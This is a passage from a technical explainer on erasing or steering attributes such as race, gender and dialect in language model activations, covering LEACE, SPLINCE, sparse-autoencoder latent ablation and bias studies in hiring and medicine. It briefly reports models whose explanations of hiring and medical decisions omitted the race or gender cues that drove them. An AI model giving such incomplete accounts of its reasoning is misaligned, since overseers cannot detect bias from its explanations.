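The two main experiments used steering, so they do not directly show what happens when a developer deletes an attribute. Mueller and colleagues only raised latents, to well above their normal strength. Ong and colleagues strengthened and weakened each behaviour by adding positive and negative multiples of its direction, then fitted one line to all the scores.

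Ong and colleagues' results are probably the better guide to removal. In the Gemma models, their edits were at most 10% of an activation's typical length. The scores also changed almost linearly with steering strength, although 12 to 23% of the tests detected some curvature, compared with the 5% expected by chance. A small removal may therefore have side effects of the opposite sign to those of strengthening the same attribute. However, their edits to Qwen were much larger, at 30 to 80% of typical length, and steering still adds the same amount to every text, whether or not the attribute is present.

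In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) zeroed one latent at a time in Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed. They tested each latent in up to 64 texts where it was active. Zeroing a latent always moves the activation at the edited layer along the same direction. If later layers passed this change on consistently, the token scores would also change in roughly the same direction in every text.

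A selection method linked latents from three types of autoencoder to the country a city is in, and 10,632 of these latents had enough measurable effects to analyse. Only 25 of them had a consistent direction of effect across texts. Another 14 to 36%, depending on the autoencoder, had effects that varied in a limited number of ways. The rest showed no simple pattern.

Hoang and colleagues also examined 239 latents that were active during tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or following a rule stated there, and found that three had a consistent direction of effect. This makes sense for copying, because removing the same latent affects the score for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Latents active during these tasks can still be important to the model. In one autoencoder, zeroing nine of them together lowered accuracy on a labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, while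 zeroing nine others that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average.

These results make it unlikely that one cosine can describe how removing a latent changes the output in every text, but the effect on a particular attribute may still be consistent. For example, zeroing a dialect latent might make "going to" more likely than "Imma" in one letter and "is" more likely than "be" in another. The token scores would change in different directions, but both letters would move towards Standard American English. Hoang and colleagues measured token scores rather than attributes, so their experiment does not provide a removal version of Ong and colleagues' matrix. To get the relevant row, the developer with the cover letters would need to delete the bias direction and score the resulting text for bias, dialect and register.

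## Edits designed to leave other attributes unchanged

The edits described so far remove an attribute and leave the developer to check for side effects afterwards. A developer can also define the edit to preserve another attribute. The most direct way is to require that the preserved attribute's reading stay the same in every text.

### Holding a second reading fixed

In the earlier example, the bias direction is u = (1, 0), the dialect direction is f = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is h = (2, 1). Directional ablation moves the activation 2 units to (0, 1), which lowers the dialect reading from 2.0 to 0.8. An edit that brings the bias reading to zero and keeps the dialect reading at 2.0 must produce an activation (0, y) with 0.8y = 2, so y = 2.5. This edit moves the activation 2.5 units to (0, 2.5).

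In general, the edit has to move the activation at right angles to f. If θ is the angle between u and f, each unit of the most efficient such movement changes the bias reading by only sin θ. The shortest distance that removes the whole bias reading is therefore

|u·h| / sin θ

In the example, cos θ is 0.6 and sin θ is 0.8, so the distance is 2/0.8 = 2.5. Preserving the other attribute multiplies the distance by 1/sin θ, as orthogonalising a steering direction does. This adds 13% at a cosine of 0.46, but the activation must move 3.2 times as far at 0.95 and about 7 times as far at 0.99. At a cosine of 1 the two readings are the same number, so no edit can remove one and keep the other.

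The extra movement can disturb other attributes. Suppose register has the direction (0, 1), at right angles to bias. Ablation leaves the register reading at 1, but the edit that protects dialect raises it to 2.5. The developer could protect register too, and θ would then be the angle between u and the span of the protected directions. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, protecting 576 random directions would increase the distance by about 15%, and protecting 2,000 would make it about 2.8 times as long. Protecting 2,304 independent directions would rule out any edit, so a developer cannot protect all 65,536 latents of a large sparse autoencoder.

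Keeping a reading fixed can also preserve an error. As explained earlier, (2, 1) may be the sum of 1.25u and 1.25f. If so, bias inflates the dialect reading. An edit that removed only 1.25u, the part the model wrote for bias, would leave 1.25f = (0.75, 1), with a dialect reading of 1.25. The bias reading would still be 0.75, but this is harmless if the reading carries no information about the attribute the developer wants to erase. The methods below require only that the reading carry no such information, not that it be zero.

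### Blocking every linear classifier

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for erasing a labelled concept by making the average activation the same for every value of the label. As noted earlier, equal averages leave a linear classifier no better than chance. Many edits achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes activations least, measured by the average squared distance. For a concept with two values, the formula simplifies to

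h' = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the average of all activations, Σ is their covariance matrix, and δ is the difference between the two groups' averages. The edit measures the concept along w, which accounts for correlations between coordinates, and subtracts it along δ. Directional ablation uses the same direction for both steps.

LEACE does not account for the attributes a developer wants to keep. Suppose the developer wants to erase the writer's group but keep dialect. Let z be 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and let y be 1 for African American English and −1 for Standard American English. The groups are equally large, and y equals z in 80% of the letters. If each activation is zu + yf, then the average activation is u + 0.6f for group A and −(u + 0.6f) for group B. LEACE subtracts z(u + 0.6f), which leaves (y − 0.6z)f.

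LEACE removes the group direction, but it also subtracts each group's average dialect strength from every letter in that group. Letters in African American English from group A fall from a dialect strength of 1 to 0.4, and the average gap between letters in the two dialects shrinks from 2 to 1.28. This 36% loss is the square of the correlation between group and dialect, so LEACE would have left dialect unchanged if the two had been uncorrelated.

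The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and only the texts used to compute the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to vectors that four image models produced for photographs of faces, erasing one facial attribute at a time. Each classifier's score was how often it ranked a photograph with the attribute above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Linear classifiers scored exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to compute the edit and 0.54 to 0.55 on new ones. Small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90 on the new photographs, so most of the information remained in a non-linear form.

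### Preserving the signal for a chosen label

SPLINCE, a method by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, adds a second requirement to LEACE. The covariance between the activations and a chosen label must stay exactly as it was. Let a be the vector of covariances between the activation's numbers and the label to erase, and b the same for the label to keep. The edit multiplies the centred activation by a matrix P that satisfies

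Pa = 0 and Pb = b

Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes activations least. No matrix meets both conditions if a and b are parallel, because P would have to delete and preserve the same direction.

In the example, a is u + 0.6f and b is 0.6u + f. SPLINCE turns the activation into 1.56(y − 0.6z)(0.6u + f). The table shows the coefficient of f, which is the strength of dialect in each kind of letter.

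| Letter | Share of letters | Before | After LEACE | After SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, African American English | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Group A, Standard American English | 10% | −1 | −1.6 | −2.5 |
| Group B, African American English | 10% | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Group B, Standard American English | 40% | −1 | −0.4 | −0.63 |

SPLINCE restores the average gap between dialects to 2, but not the strength in each letter. It also writes 0.6 units of u for every unit of f. The dialect label was correlated with u in the original data, so preserving the label's covariance also preserves that correlation. If a later layer uses u when lowering an applicant's score, it still receives a signal that partly follows dialect.

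Holstege and colleagues compared SPLINCE with earlier methods on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled with profession and gender, and on WinoBias, which tests whether a model resolves pronouns by occupational stereotypes. SPLINCE removed the protected attribute with less damage to performance on the main task, but this advantage depends on how the edited activations are used. Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections delete the same subspace, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either one.

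As the table shows, both edits leave only y − 0.6z, which SPLINCE multiplies by a larger constant. A refitted classifier can cancel that constant by changing its weights, and so make the same predictions after either edit. A penalty on large weights interferes with this adjustment, so the theorem does not cover regularised classifiers. He and colleagues found the predicted similarity in chest X-rays, where refitted linear classifiers scored within 0.009 of each other after the two edits.

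A developer who edits a language model without retraining it cannot rely on this adjustment, because the later layers keep their old weights. Suppose a later layer treats a letter as African American English if the dialect strength exceeds 0.5. After LEACE, it would miss the four fifths of dialect letters that have a strength of 0.4. After SPLINCE, it would detect every dialect letter. The same information remains after either edit, but only SPLINCE leaves it at a strength that this layer can use.

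### When the erased and kept attributes are correlated

Before either edit, dialect strength was the same for both groups. Afterwards, letters in African American English have a strength of 0.4 or 0.63 in group A and 1.6 or 2.5 in group B. Anyone who knows a letter's dialect can now infer the writer's group from its dialect strength, which used to encode only dialect.

He and colleagues prove that this problem has no linear solution. If group and dialect are correlated, no edit can do all of the following:

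- make the groups' averages equal over all letters
- make them equal within each dialect
- keep a linear signal for dialect.

If dialect strength had the same average in both groups within each dialect, the group that uses the dialect more would have a higher average overall. A similar conflict applies to non-linear methods. If an edited activation is fully independent of group but still contains information about dialect, it must reveal something about group once the dialect is known.

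To measure the side effects, He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays. They tried to erase information about whether a chest tube was present, which reveals past treatment, while keeping information about whether a lung had collapsed. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, but a small neural network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Among images with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable after the edit, with a score of 0.771, down from 0.870. The proof applies to activations from any model, but these losses may differ in size for text.

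Using each example's true label does not avoid the problem. *LEACE* also describes an "oracle" version that uses the label to subtract the difference between the groups' averages. This version makes a smaller change but requires a label for every text, including new ones. He and colleagues tested an equivalent correction that others had proposed for medical images. After the correction, small neural networks detected the tube within each diagnosis better than before any edit, by 0.066 to 0.142. The correction subtracts part of the diagnosis along with the tube, as LEACE subtracted part of dialect in the example, and the amount subtracted reveals the label.

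He and colleagues propose equalising the averages only within each diagnosis. This cut the linear classifier's loss on collapsed lungs from 0.176 to 0.042, and the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis as after LEACE (0.767). In the cover-letter example, the same approach would restore dialect strengths of 1 and −1 in both groups and erase any information about group that dialect doesn't already provide. This might stop a model from marking down applicants because of their names, but the activation would still contain all the evidence a model uses to mark them down for habitual "be".

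The approach also needs enough examples of every combination of attributes. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and letters in African American English by people outside the community may be just as rare. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, the approach improved only slightly on LEACE, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

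A developer can estimate part of the loss in advance with a formula from He and colleagues. The formula predicts the loss that comes from comparing examples in different groups, using only classifier scores from unedited data and the correlation between the labels. Its average error for the faces was about 0.003. For the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128. The formula applies to linear classifiers and greatly overestimates the loss for small neural networks.

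### Whether erasure harms other uses

Erasing an attribute may do little harm when it has little to do with later uses. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) studied document embeddings, which represent whole texts as single vectors and are used to find similar texts. These vectors often reflect a text's language or source as well as its subject. The researchers used LEACE to erase language from the embeddings of Swiss court case summaries, then searched for the French version of each German summary and vice versa. With one multilingual model, the right document ranked first in 18% of searches before the edit and 75% afterwards.

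Fan and colleagues tested whether erasure had damaged the embeddings in other ways. They used two edits, one fitted to congressional bills and newspaper articles and the other to legal summaries from two sources. They applied each edit to two models and ran 16 standard retrieval and similarity tests on unrelated texts. The largest drop in these 64 comparisons was 0.009, on scales with a maximum of 1. Retrieval compares the vectors directly, without refitting a classifier, so the result is relevant to systems whose later steps stay fixed.

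Two edits that seem equally good at removing an unwanted attribute may have very different side effects. Fan and colleagues also tried removing the direction along which the embeddings varied most, which often coincided with the source. For one model, this worked as well as LEACE at matching summaries of the same Supreme Court case from Wikipedia and the legal archive Oyez. The right match ranked first 74% of the time after either edit. In a related model, however, the same kind of edit lowered the score on an unrelated test about corporate lobbying from 0.915 to about 0.01, while with LEACE the score stayed above 0.91.

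The LEACE result is encouraging but limited for the developer with the cover letters. The tests only measured whether embeddings still captured what texts were about, so an edit could pass all of them while changing dialect or formality. Source and language also had little connection with the subjects of the test documents. Fan and colleagues note that erasing an attribute can distort remaining content that depends on it, as dialect depends on social group.

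### Non-linear erasure

Small neural networks can often recover what LEACE hides from linear classifiers. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) try to remove this non-linear information too, without labels for the attributes they want to keep. They train two networks together. An encoder turns each activation into a new vector, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that vector and the concept's label. Training minimises

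reconstruction error + λ × dependence between the new vector and the label

where λ sets how strongly training penalises dependence. The decoder receives the label separately, so the encoder has no need to store the concept. It does have to store everything else, or the decoder could not rebuild the activation. Simai and colleagues prove that with perfect reconstruction and complete independence, the new vector retains as much information about the activation as any vector independent of the concept can.

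One method erased gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model, on the Bias in Bios dataset. Separate classifiers trained on the edited activations predicted gender with 56% accuracy, close to chance, and profession with 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier method reached 56% for profession, or 61% when it was trained with profession labels. On a benchmark of tweets that labels race by dialect, the new method did at least as well as the earlier method trained with task labels.

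The theorem that the new vector retains all other information assumes that this information is statistically independent of the erased concept. Dialect and social group are not independent, nor are profession and gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that an edit cannot then completely erase one attribute and completely preserve the other, which the proof by He and colleagues also implies. In a simulation, small departures from independence caused correspondingly small losses. For strongly linked attributes, the method only improves the trade-off between erasure and preservation.

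Later layers of a language model cannot use the encoder's new vector, so the decoder has to turn it back into an activation, with a label that the developer chooses. Simai and colleagues did this to make Qwen2.5-7B less toxic, editing its activations just before the model chose each word. They computed how the decoded activation changed when the label switched from toxic to non-toxic, and added that change to the original activation. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074. Although the method is designed to change only one attribute, the similarity between the prompt and the model's continuation also fell, from 0.387 to 0.352, and the text became slightly less fluent. At three times the strength, toxicity fell to 0.018, but similarity dropped to 0.263 and perplexity doubled. These results compared well with those of simpler edits.

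### Protecting attributes without naming them

A developer may not know which attributes need protection. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* deals with this by assigning a cost to every possible change in an activation:

cost = (h' − h)ᵀM(h' − h)

The matrix M is the second moment of the reference activations, which is the average of xxᵀ over activations x on ordinary text. The penalty for a change is therefore its average squared dot product with these activations. It is larger for changes along directions that the model uses often and strongly, and along combinations of features that tend to be active together.

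The paper uses this cost function for steering and also requires edits to preserve an activation's length. For removal, we can drop that requirement. Suppose M = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], so that the two numbers in an activation tend to rise together. To remove the bias reading from (2, 1), the edit that minimizes the function moves the activation to (0, 2). This is a longer move than ablation to (0, 1), but the function's value is 3 instead of 4. The dialect reading falls from 2.0 to 1.6, compared with 0.8 under ablation, even though the developer never specified a dialect direction.

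Dialect benefits here because (0.6, 0.8) lies near the direction in which ordinary activations are largest. An attribute along (0.8, −0.6), which the model uses less, would fare worse, with its reading falling by 2.2 instead of 1.6. If the reference text contains little African American English, the features that represent it contribute little to M, and the method may protect the features of Standard American English by changing these more. The developer could reduce this risk by computing M on text that includes many letters written in the dialect.

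### Why protection at one layer may not reach the output

LEACE and SPLINCE remove or protect only what the developer has labelled, so mistakes in the labels affect the edit. If a "dialect" label mostly tracks casual writing, SPLINCE will preserve casual writing. Weighting by M needs no labels, but it protects attributes only on average and in proportion to their use.

These guarantees also apply only to the edited layer. Later layers are non-linear, so they may recover a concept that LEACE has hidden from linear classifiers, as the small networks did with faces. A developer can repeat the erasure at every layer, but each additional edit could affect other attributes.

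An edit that leaves an attribute's reading unchanged at the edited layer may still change it at later layers. In the earlier example of a one-way side effect, ablating bias did not change the dialect reading at the edited layer but lowered it from 2 to 1 at a later layer. The layers in between add half of the bias reading to the dialect reading, and ablating bias removed that contribution.

The later layers compute half the first number plus the second, so the developer has to hold that combination fixed to keep the later reading at 2. The edit must then move the activation from (2, 1) to (0, 2), a distance of 2.24. The distance formula still applies, with θ now measured from the direction (0.5, 1), scaled to unit length. In a real model, the developer would have to estimate that direction. Ong and colleagues used estimates of this kind to forecast changes in the output, and their forecasts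 were only roughly accurate.

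## Removing demographic bias while keeping knowledge of the group

Knowledge about a social group can be useful even where bias against the group is harmful. A medical model should retain the fact that high blood pressure in pregnancy is more common among Black patients, but its assessment of a particular patient should be based on that patient's notes. Several research teams have tried to remove a bias while keeping the related knowledge. They worked with names, explicit mentions of race, and gendered words rather than dialect, and they differ in how much they tested besides the bias itself.

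### Stereotypes about professions

Shan and Mueller tested whether they could remove stereotypes about professions from Gemma-2-9B without making it worse at recognising the race or gender associated with a name. Each prompt listed eight names or eight professions and asked the model to write a label after each one. For names, a label could be right or wrong, and the unedited model was right about race 94.9% of the time. Professions have no right answer, so the researchers measured how far the model's labels were from an even split between Black, White, Asian and Hispanic. The score for a profession is

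Σ P(c) log₂(P(c)/R(c))

where P(c) is the share of labels that went to group c and R(c) is the reference share, here 1/4. The published scores appear to be in bits, which means that an even split scores 0 and always giving the same label scores 2. A profession that the model called White half the time and Asian half the time would score 1. The unedited model averaged 0.910.

The edit zeroed up to 100 latents per layer at the last token before each label. Shan and Mueller chose these latents by attribution or by correlation. Attribution uses gradients to estimate how much each latent affects the probability of the label, and correlation identifies latents that are active when a particular group is present. They also tried removing only the latents selected by both methods, and only those selected by attribution but not by correlation.

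| Task used to choose latents | Latents removed | Accuracy on names | Race bias for professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Names | On both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Names | Attribution only | 93.1% | 0.615 |
| Professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
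| Professions | On both lists | 94.6% | 0.911 |
| Professions | Attribution only | 94.5% | 0.653 |

The best edit lowered race bias by 34.2% and accuracy on names by 2.1%. Removing the name latents on both lists instead raised the bias by 96%. For most professions, the model then chose the same race almost every time. Removing the profession latents chosen by correlation lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and raised the bias by 11%.

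The effects of the edits also were not additive. The attribution list for names can be split into two sets, the latents that are also on the correlation list and the latents that are not. Removing the shared latents raised race bias by 96% and removing the others lowered it by 32%, but removing both sets lowered it by 34%. A developer who tested the two sets separately would have expected the full edit to increase the bias. Mueller and colleagues found that steering effects were additive. The results differ perhaps partly because the bias score is not a linear function of the model's preferences.

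The change in score also varied by profession, which the average doesn't show. After the best edit, the score fell by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers but rose by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters. A lower score does not always mean less stereotyping, because a model that labelled professions at random would score close to zero. The high accuracy on names shows that the model could still follow the instructions and recognise race, but not that it kept its other knowledge about professions.

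### Side effects on knowledge about education

Another of Shan and Mueller's tasks comes closer to testing that knowledge. The model had to choose an education level, from high school to doctoral, for each profession, and the task compared its answers with US labour statistics instead of an even split. A higher score therefore means the model's answers are further from those statistics.

Removing the attribution latents for this task raised the score by 75.5%. The model then answered "Bachelor" for almost everything. It assigned counselors a master's degree 75% of the time before the edit and a bachelor's degree 86% of the time afterwards. Removing the correlation latents instead lowered the score by 30.7%, although some answers got worse. The unedited model always assigned lawyers a doctoral degree, which American lawyers normally need, but the edited model did so only 43% of the time.

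Edits aimed at race and gender also changed the education score. Removing the attribution latents for race and profession lowered race bias by 23% and accuracy on names by only 0.6%, but it raised the education score by 19%. The equivalent edit for gender raised it by 34%. Accuracy on names alone would have been a poor test for side effects.

### How strong the gender result is

The best gender edit raised accuracy on names from 87.3% to 88.0% and lowered gender bias for professions by 6.1%. Shan and Mueller take this as a sign that gender bias is easier than race bias to separate from recognition. But each of the 41 professions appeared in only eight prompts, and nearly all the average improvement came from cooks, CEOs and supervisors.

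If a model gives a profession the same gender in all eight prompts, the score is 1. Changing one of the eight labels lowers the score by 0.54, to 0.46. The scores for CEOs and supervisors changed by exactly 0.54. The whole 6.1% reduction may therefore come from about three changed labels out of 328.

Winogender, a second test, gives better evidence. A model must work out whom a pronoun refers to in 720 sentences, and in 240 of them the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the occupation mentioned. Removing gender latents raised accuracy on those 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, and accuracy on the full set also rose. All four ways of choosing latents brought accuracy on the 240 to at least 78%, including two that had not lowered the bias score for professions. The edits seem to reduce reliance on gender stereotypes, but how the latents were chosen made little difference on this test.

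### Whether bias and recognition are independent

Shan and Mueller examined the text that activated the most influential latents in their best edits. The latents they give as examples respond to dates and quantities, technical terms and computer code rather than to names or groups. The researchers suggest that the model associates formal, technical language with competence, and competence with particular groups. If so, removing these latents might also change the register of the model's writing.

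The list format might also explain why these latents matter. The edit acts just before the label in a rigidly formatted list, where latents for code and numbers could help the model predict what comes next. Removing attribution latents raised the perplexity of the lists by 30% on average, which suggests messier formatting, although the best race edit raised it by only 3.4%. The results also depended on the order of the list. When the label came before the name or profession, every race edit lowered accuracy on names and raised race bias.

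Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms, but they also describe race bias as deeply entangled with recognition. The best edit cut race bias by a third and left recognition almost intact, which shows that the two are at least partly separable in the output. This edit was the best of eight, though, so its benefit might be smaller on new prompts. Independence is a stronger claim than partial separability, because it would mean that edits to one generally leave the other unchanged. The 14.5% loss of accuracy and the failures with the reversed list are evidence against that.

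### Hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested models for bias on a task much closer to the cover-letter example. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names and pronouns to suggest different races and genders, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups with otherwise identical résumés.

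Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the gaps in the four open models were below 2 percentage points. Adding a company's description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 points. Unlike in the cover-letter example, the bias favoured Black candidates and women. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description did not eliminate it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models given Japanese résumés also favoured women, even when instructed to disregard the candidate's name and gender.

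A developer can't find this bias by reading the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either attribute. Karvonen and Marks found the bias only by comparing decisions on matched résumés.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios and applied affine editing at every layer and token. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly white one such as Georgetown. A direction computed from one kind of clue can therefore reduce bias triggered by another. The edit may also reduce bias triggered by dialect, which Karvonen and Marks did not test.

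They checked for side effects on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, and on the overall share of candidates each model accepted.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change in acceptance, simple prompts | Change in acceptance, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | −1.4 points | −6.8 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.3 points | −0.3 points |
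| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | +1.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | −0.7 points | +13.5 points |

MMLU losses were small except in Gemma-3 12B, and even that loss was minor compared with the failures that plain ablation caused in the Gemma-3 models.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance under realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias. That cannot fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. At the new rate, a company using the model would interview about a quarter more people. Suppose the model had favoured Black candidates by 12 points, the largest gap in the averaged results, and women by another 12. Accepting everyone at the same rate as Black women would then raise the overall rate by only 12 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general, which a comparison between groups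 would miss because it affects all of them.

The researchers did not test whether the edited models could still recognise race or gender. They say they aimed to make hiring decisions fair, not to erase every demographic concept, and that a model might still associate nurses with caregiving. But giving every text the same race reading at every layer could well weaken the model's ability to recognise race, and MMLU is not designed to detect that. The loss might be acceptable in a system that only answers yes or no to job applications, but it would matter more if a company also used the edited model to write to customers.

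### A latent for Black identity in medical notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for latents that predict a patient's race. To find them, they trained a classifier to distinguish Black patients from white patients using the latents active on their hospital discharge notes. Only 4.3% of the notes mention race. The most predictive latent in Gemma-2-2B fired on "Black" and "African-American" and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure that develops in pregnancy). It also fired on cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. They found similar latents in Gemma-2-9B and gpt-oss-20b.

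To see whether this latent affects the output, Ahsan and Wallace raised it while the models read about 500 patients, then asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason. Raising latents for white identity changed the share by −1 and +9 points, but these latents came from later layers, so the comparison is not exact.

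The model may answer "yes" more often because it infers a risk of violence from the patient's race. Autoencoders can merge concepts that often occur together, so the latent may instead carry information about violence itself. In that case, removing the latent would also remove some information about arrests and injuries that a doctor might need.

Ahsan and Wallace then tried removing the latent. They asked the models to invent 500 short case descriptions of patients with each condition and counted how many of the patients were Black. As a comparison, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to avoid stereotypes.

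| Condition | Model | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Removing the latent worked better than the prompt for all three conditions, but part of the change may come from the autoencoder itself. Ahsan and Wallace replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, apparently without adding back the reconstruction error, and did not report a control that used the reconstruction with the latent left in place. They also did not report whether the case descriptions remained medically accurate. A lower share of Black patients is not always better, since fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common among Black patients.

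### Why the same edit failed on realistic medical tasks

The results were much weaker when the models had to make a decision about a particular patient. Ahsan and Wallace took summaries of real hospital stays, wrote that the patient was African-American in one version and white in the other, and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also used 100 written cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. They measured bias as how much larger the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" was for the Black patient than for the white patient. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each token.

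Before any edit, all five combinations of task and model showed a significant difference by race, ranging from 0.15 for cocaine abuse to 0.51 for uterine fibroids. In the pain cases, the 2B model was more likely to give medication to Black patients, while the 9B model was less likely to.

This time the researchers removed every latent they could find for race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The difference fell by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension and did not change in the other three tests. Removing race latents in five layers instead of one did not help. Prompting the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five tests, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made the model more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

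Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race may be concentrated in a few latents in simple tasks but spread out and mixed with medical concepts in realistic ones. If so, removing more of it would risk removing medical knowledge too. Alternatively, the autoencoders may have failed to capture the information that the models used. The latents the researchers removed had little effect on the answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the side effects of an edit that did remove the bias.

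The medical results may differ from the hiring results as much because of the edits as because of the tasks. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, changing whatever lay along a direction that separated the groups. Ahsan and Wallace removed a few latents in at most five layers, so the same information may remain in other latents or in the reconstruction error. Applying the hiring edit to the medical tasks, and also testing medical accuracy, would help show which difference matters.

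### Stereotypes about other groups

Removing a latent associated with a stereotype can also strengthen it. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) selected latents that responded differently to a stereotyped answer and an alternative, such as "grandfather" and "grandson" in a question about who struggled with a phone. They zeroed these latents one at a time in three models and measured the effect on a separate set of stereotypes in English, Spanish and Dutch.

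Removing latents from one set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B raised bias about disability by 0.280 on average, while removing those for Gemma-2-9B lowered it by 0.090. Across all types of stereotype, bias fell significantly in 9.6% of the tests on those Llama latents, compared with 1.8 to 4.3% for the other three sets of autoencoders. Those lower rates are not far from the 2.5% expected by chance at the usual significance threshold.

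Tumurchuluun and colleagues also tested whether each latent had a consistent effect across types of stereotype. They divided the spread of its effects by their average size and counted a result below 0.5 as consistent. For example, a latent whose removal lowered age bias by 0.2 and raised gender bias by 0.2 would fail. None of the latents passed for types of stereotype, whereas 6 to 18% passed the equivalent test for languages. This is not very surprising, since the researchers had picked each latent for a particular type of stereotype, but it means that a developer who removes a latent to reduce one bias should measure the others as well.

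The layer where a stereotype is easiest to detect is also an unreliable guide to where to edit it. Probes detected the stereotyped answers best in the middle layers, but the activations influenced the output most at the last layer, 36 to 53% of the model's depth away.

Removing one unit at a time may also be too weak an edit. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) reports that removing a single unit never lowered the likelihood of stereotyped sentences by more than 2.38%. The paper attributes this to redundancy, with many units contributing to the same stereotype. A developer may therefore need to remove a large group of latents, as Shan and Mueller did, which creates more opportunities for side effects.

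### Removing gender from a classifier

An edit can be much more successful when the model performs only one task. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could do well by detecting gender instead of profession. The researchers then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

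Their method, called SHIFT, relies on human judgement. They used gradients to find the latents that most influenced the classifier, read text that activated each one, and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. They removed 55 of 67 latents for Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 for Gemma-2-2B. They could then retrain the classifier's final layer on the edited activations, using the same biased training data.

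| | Pythia-70M: profession | Pythia-70M: gender | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| After the edit | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| After retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. After the edit and retraining, both classifiers were about as accurate as those trained on balanced data. They also worked well for every combination of gender and profession. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy for the worst combination rose from 18.2% to 92.9%. Removing the same number of random latents had almost no effect.

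Marks and colleagues found one side effect. Before retraining, the edited Gemma classifier identified profession correctly only 76.0% of the time, and only half the time for the worst combination of profession and gender, so the edit had removed or weakened some useful information. Retraining made up for this loss, which is easy in a classifier with two possible answers. They did not test whether the edited language models could still understand gender or write normally.

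The company with the cover letters could use a similar approach if it scored applicants with a separate classifier. It could remove latents only when running that classifier and leave the letter-writing model unedited. But someone would have to decide which latents are irrelevant to the job. This is harder for dialect than for gender, because a latent for habitual "be" may help the classifier understand what an applicant has done.

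### Separating stereotyped from factual gender

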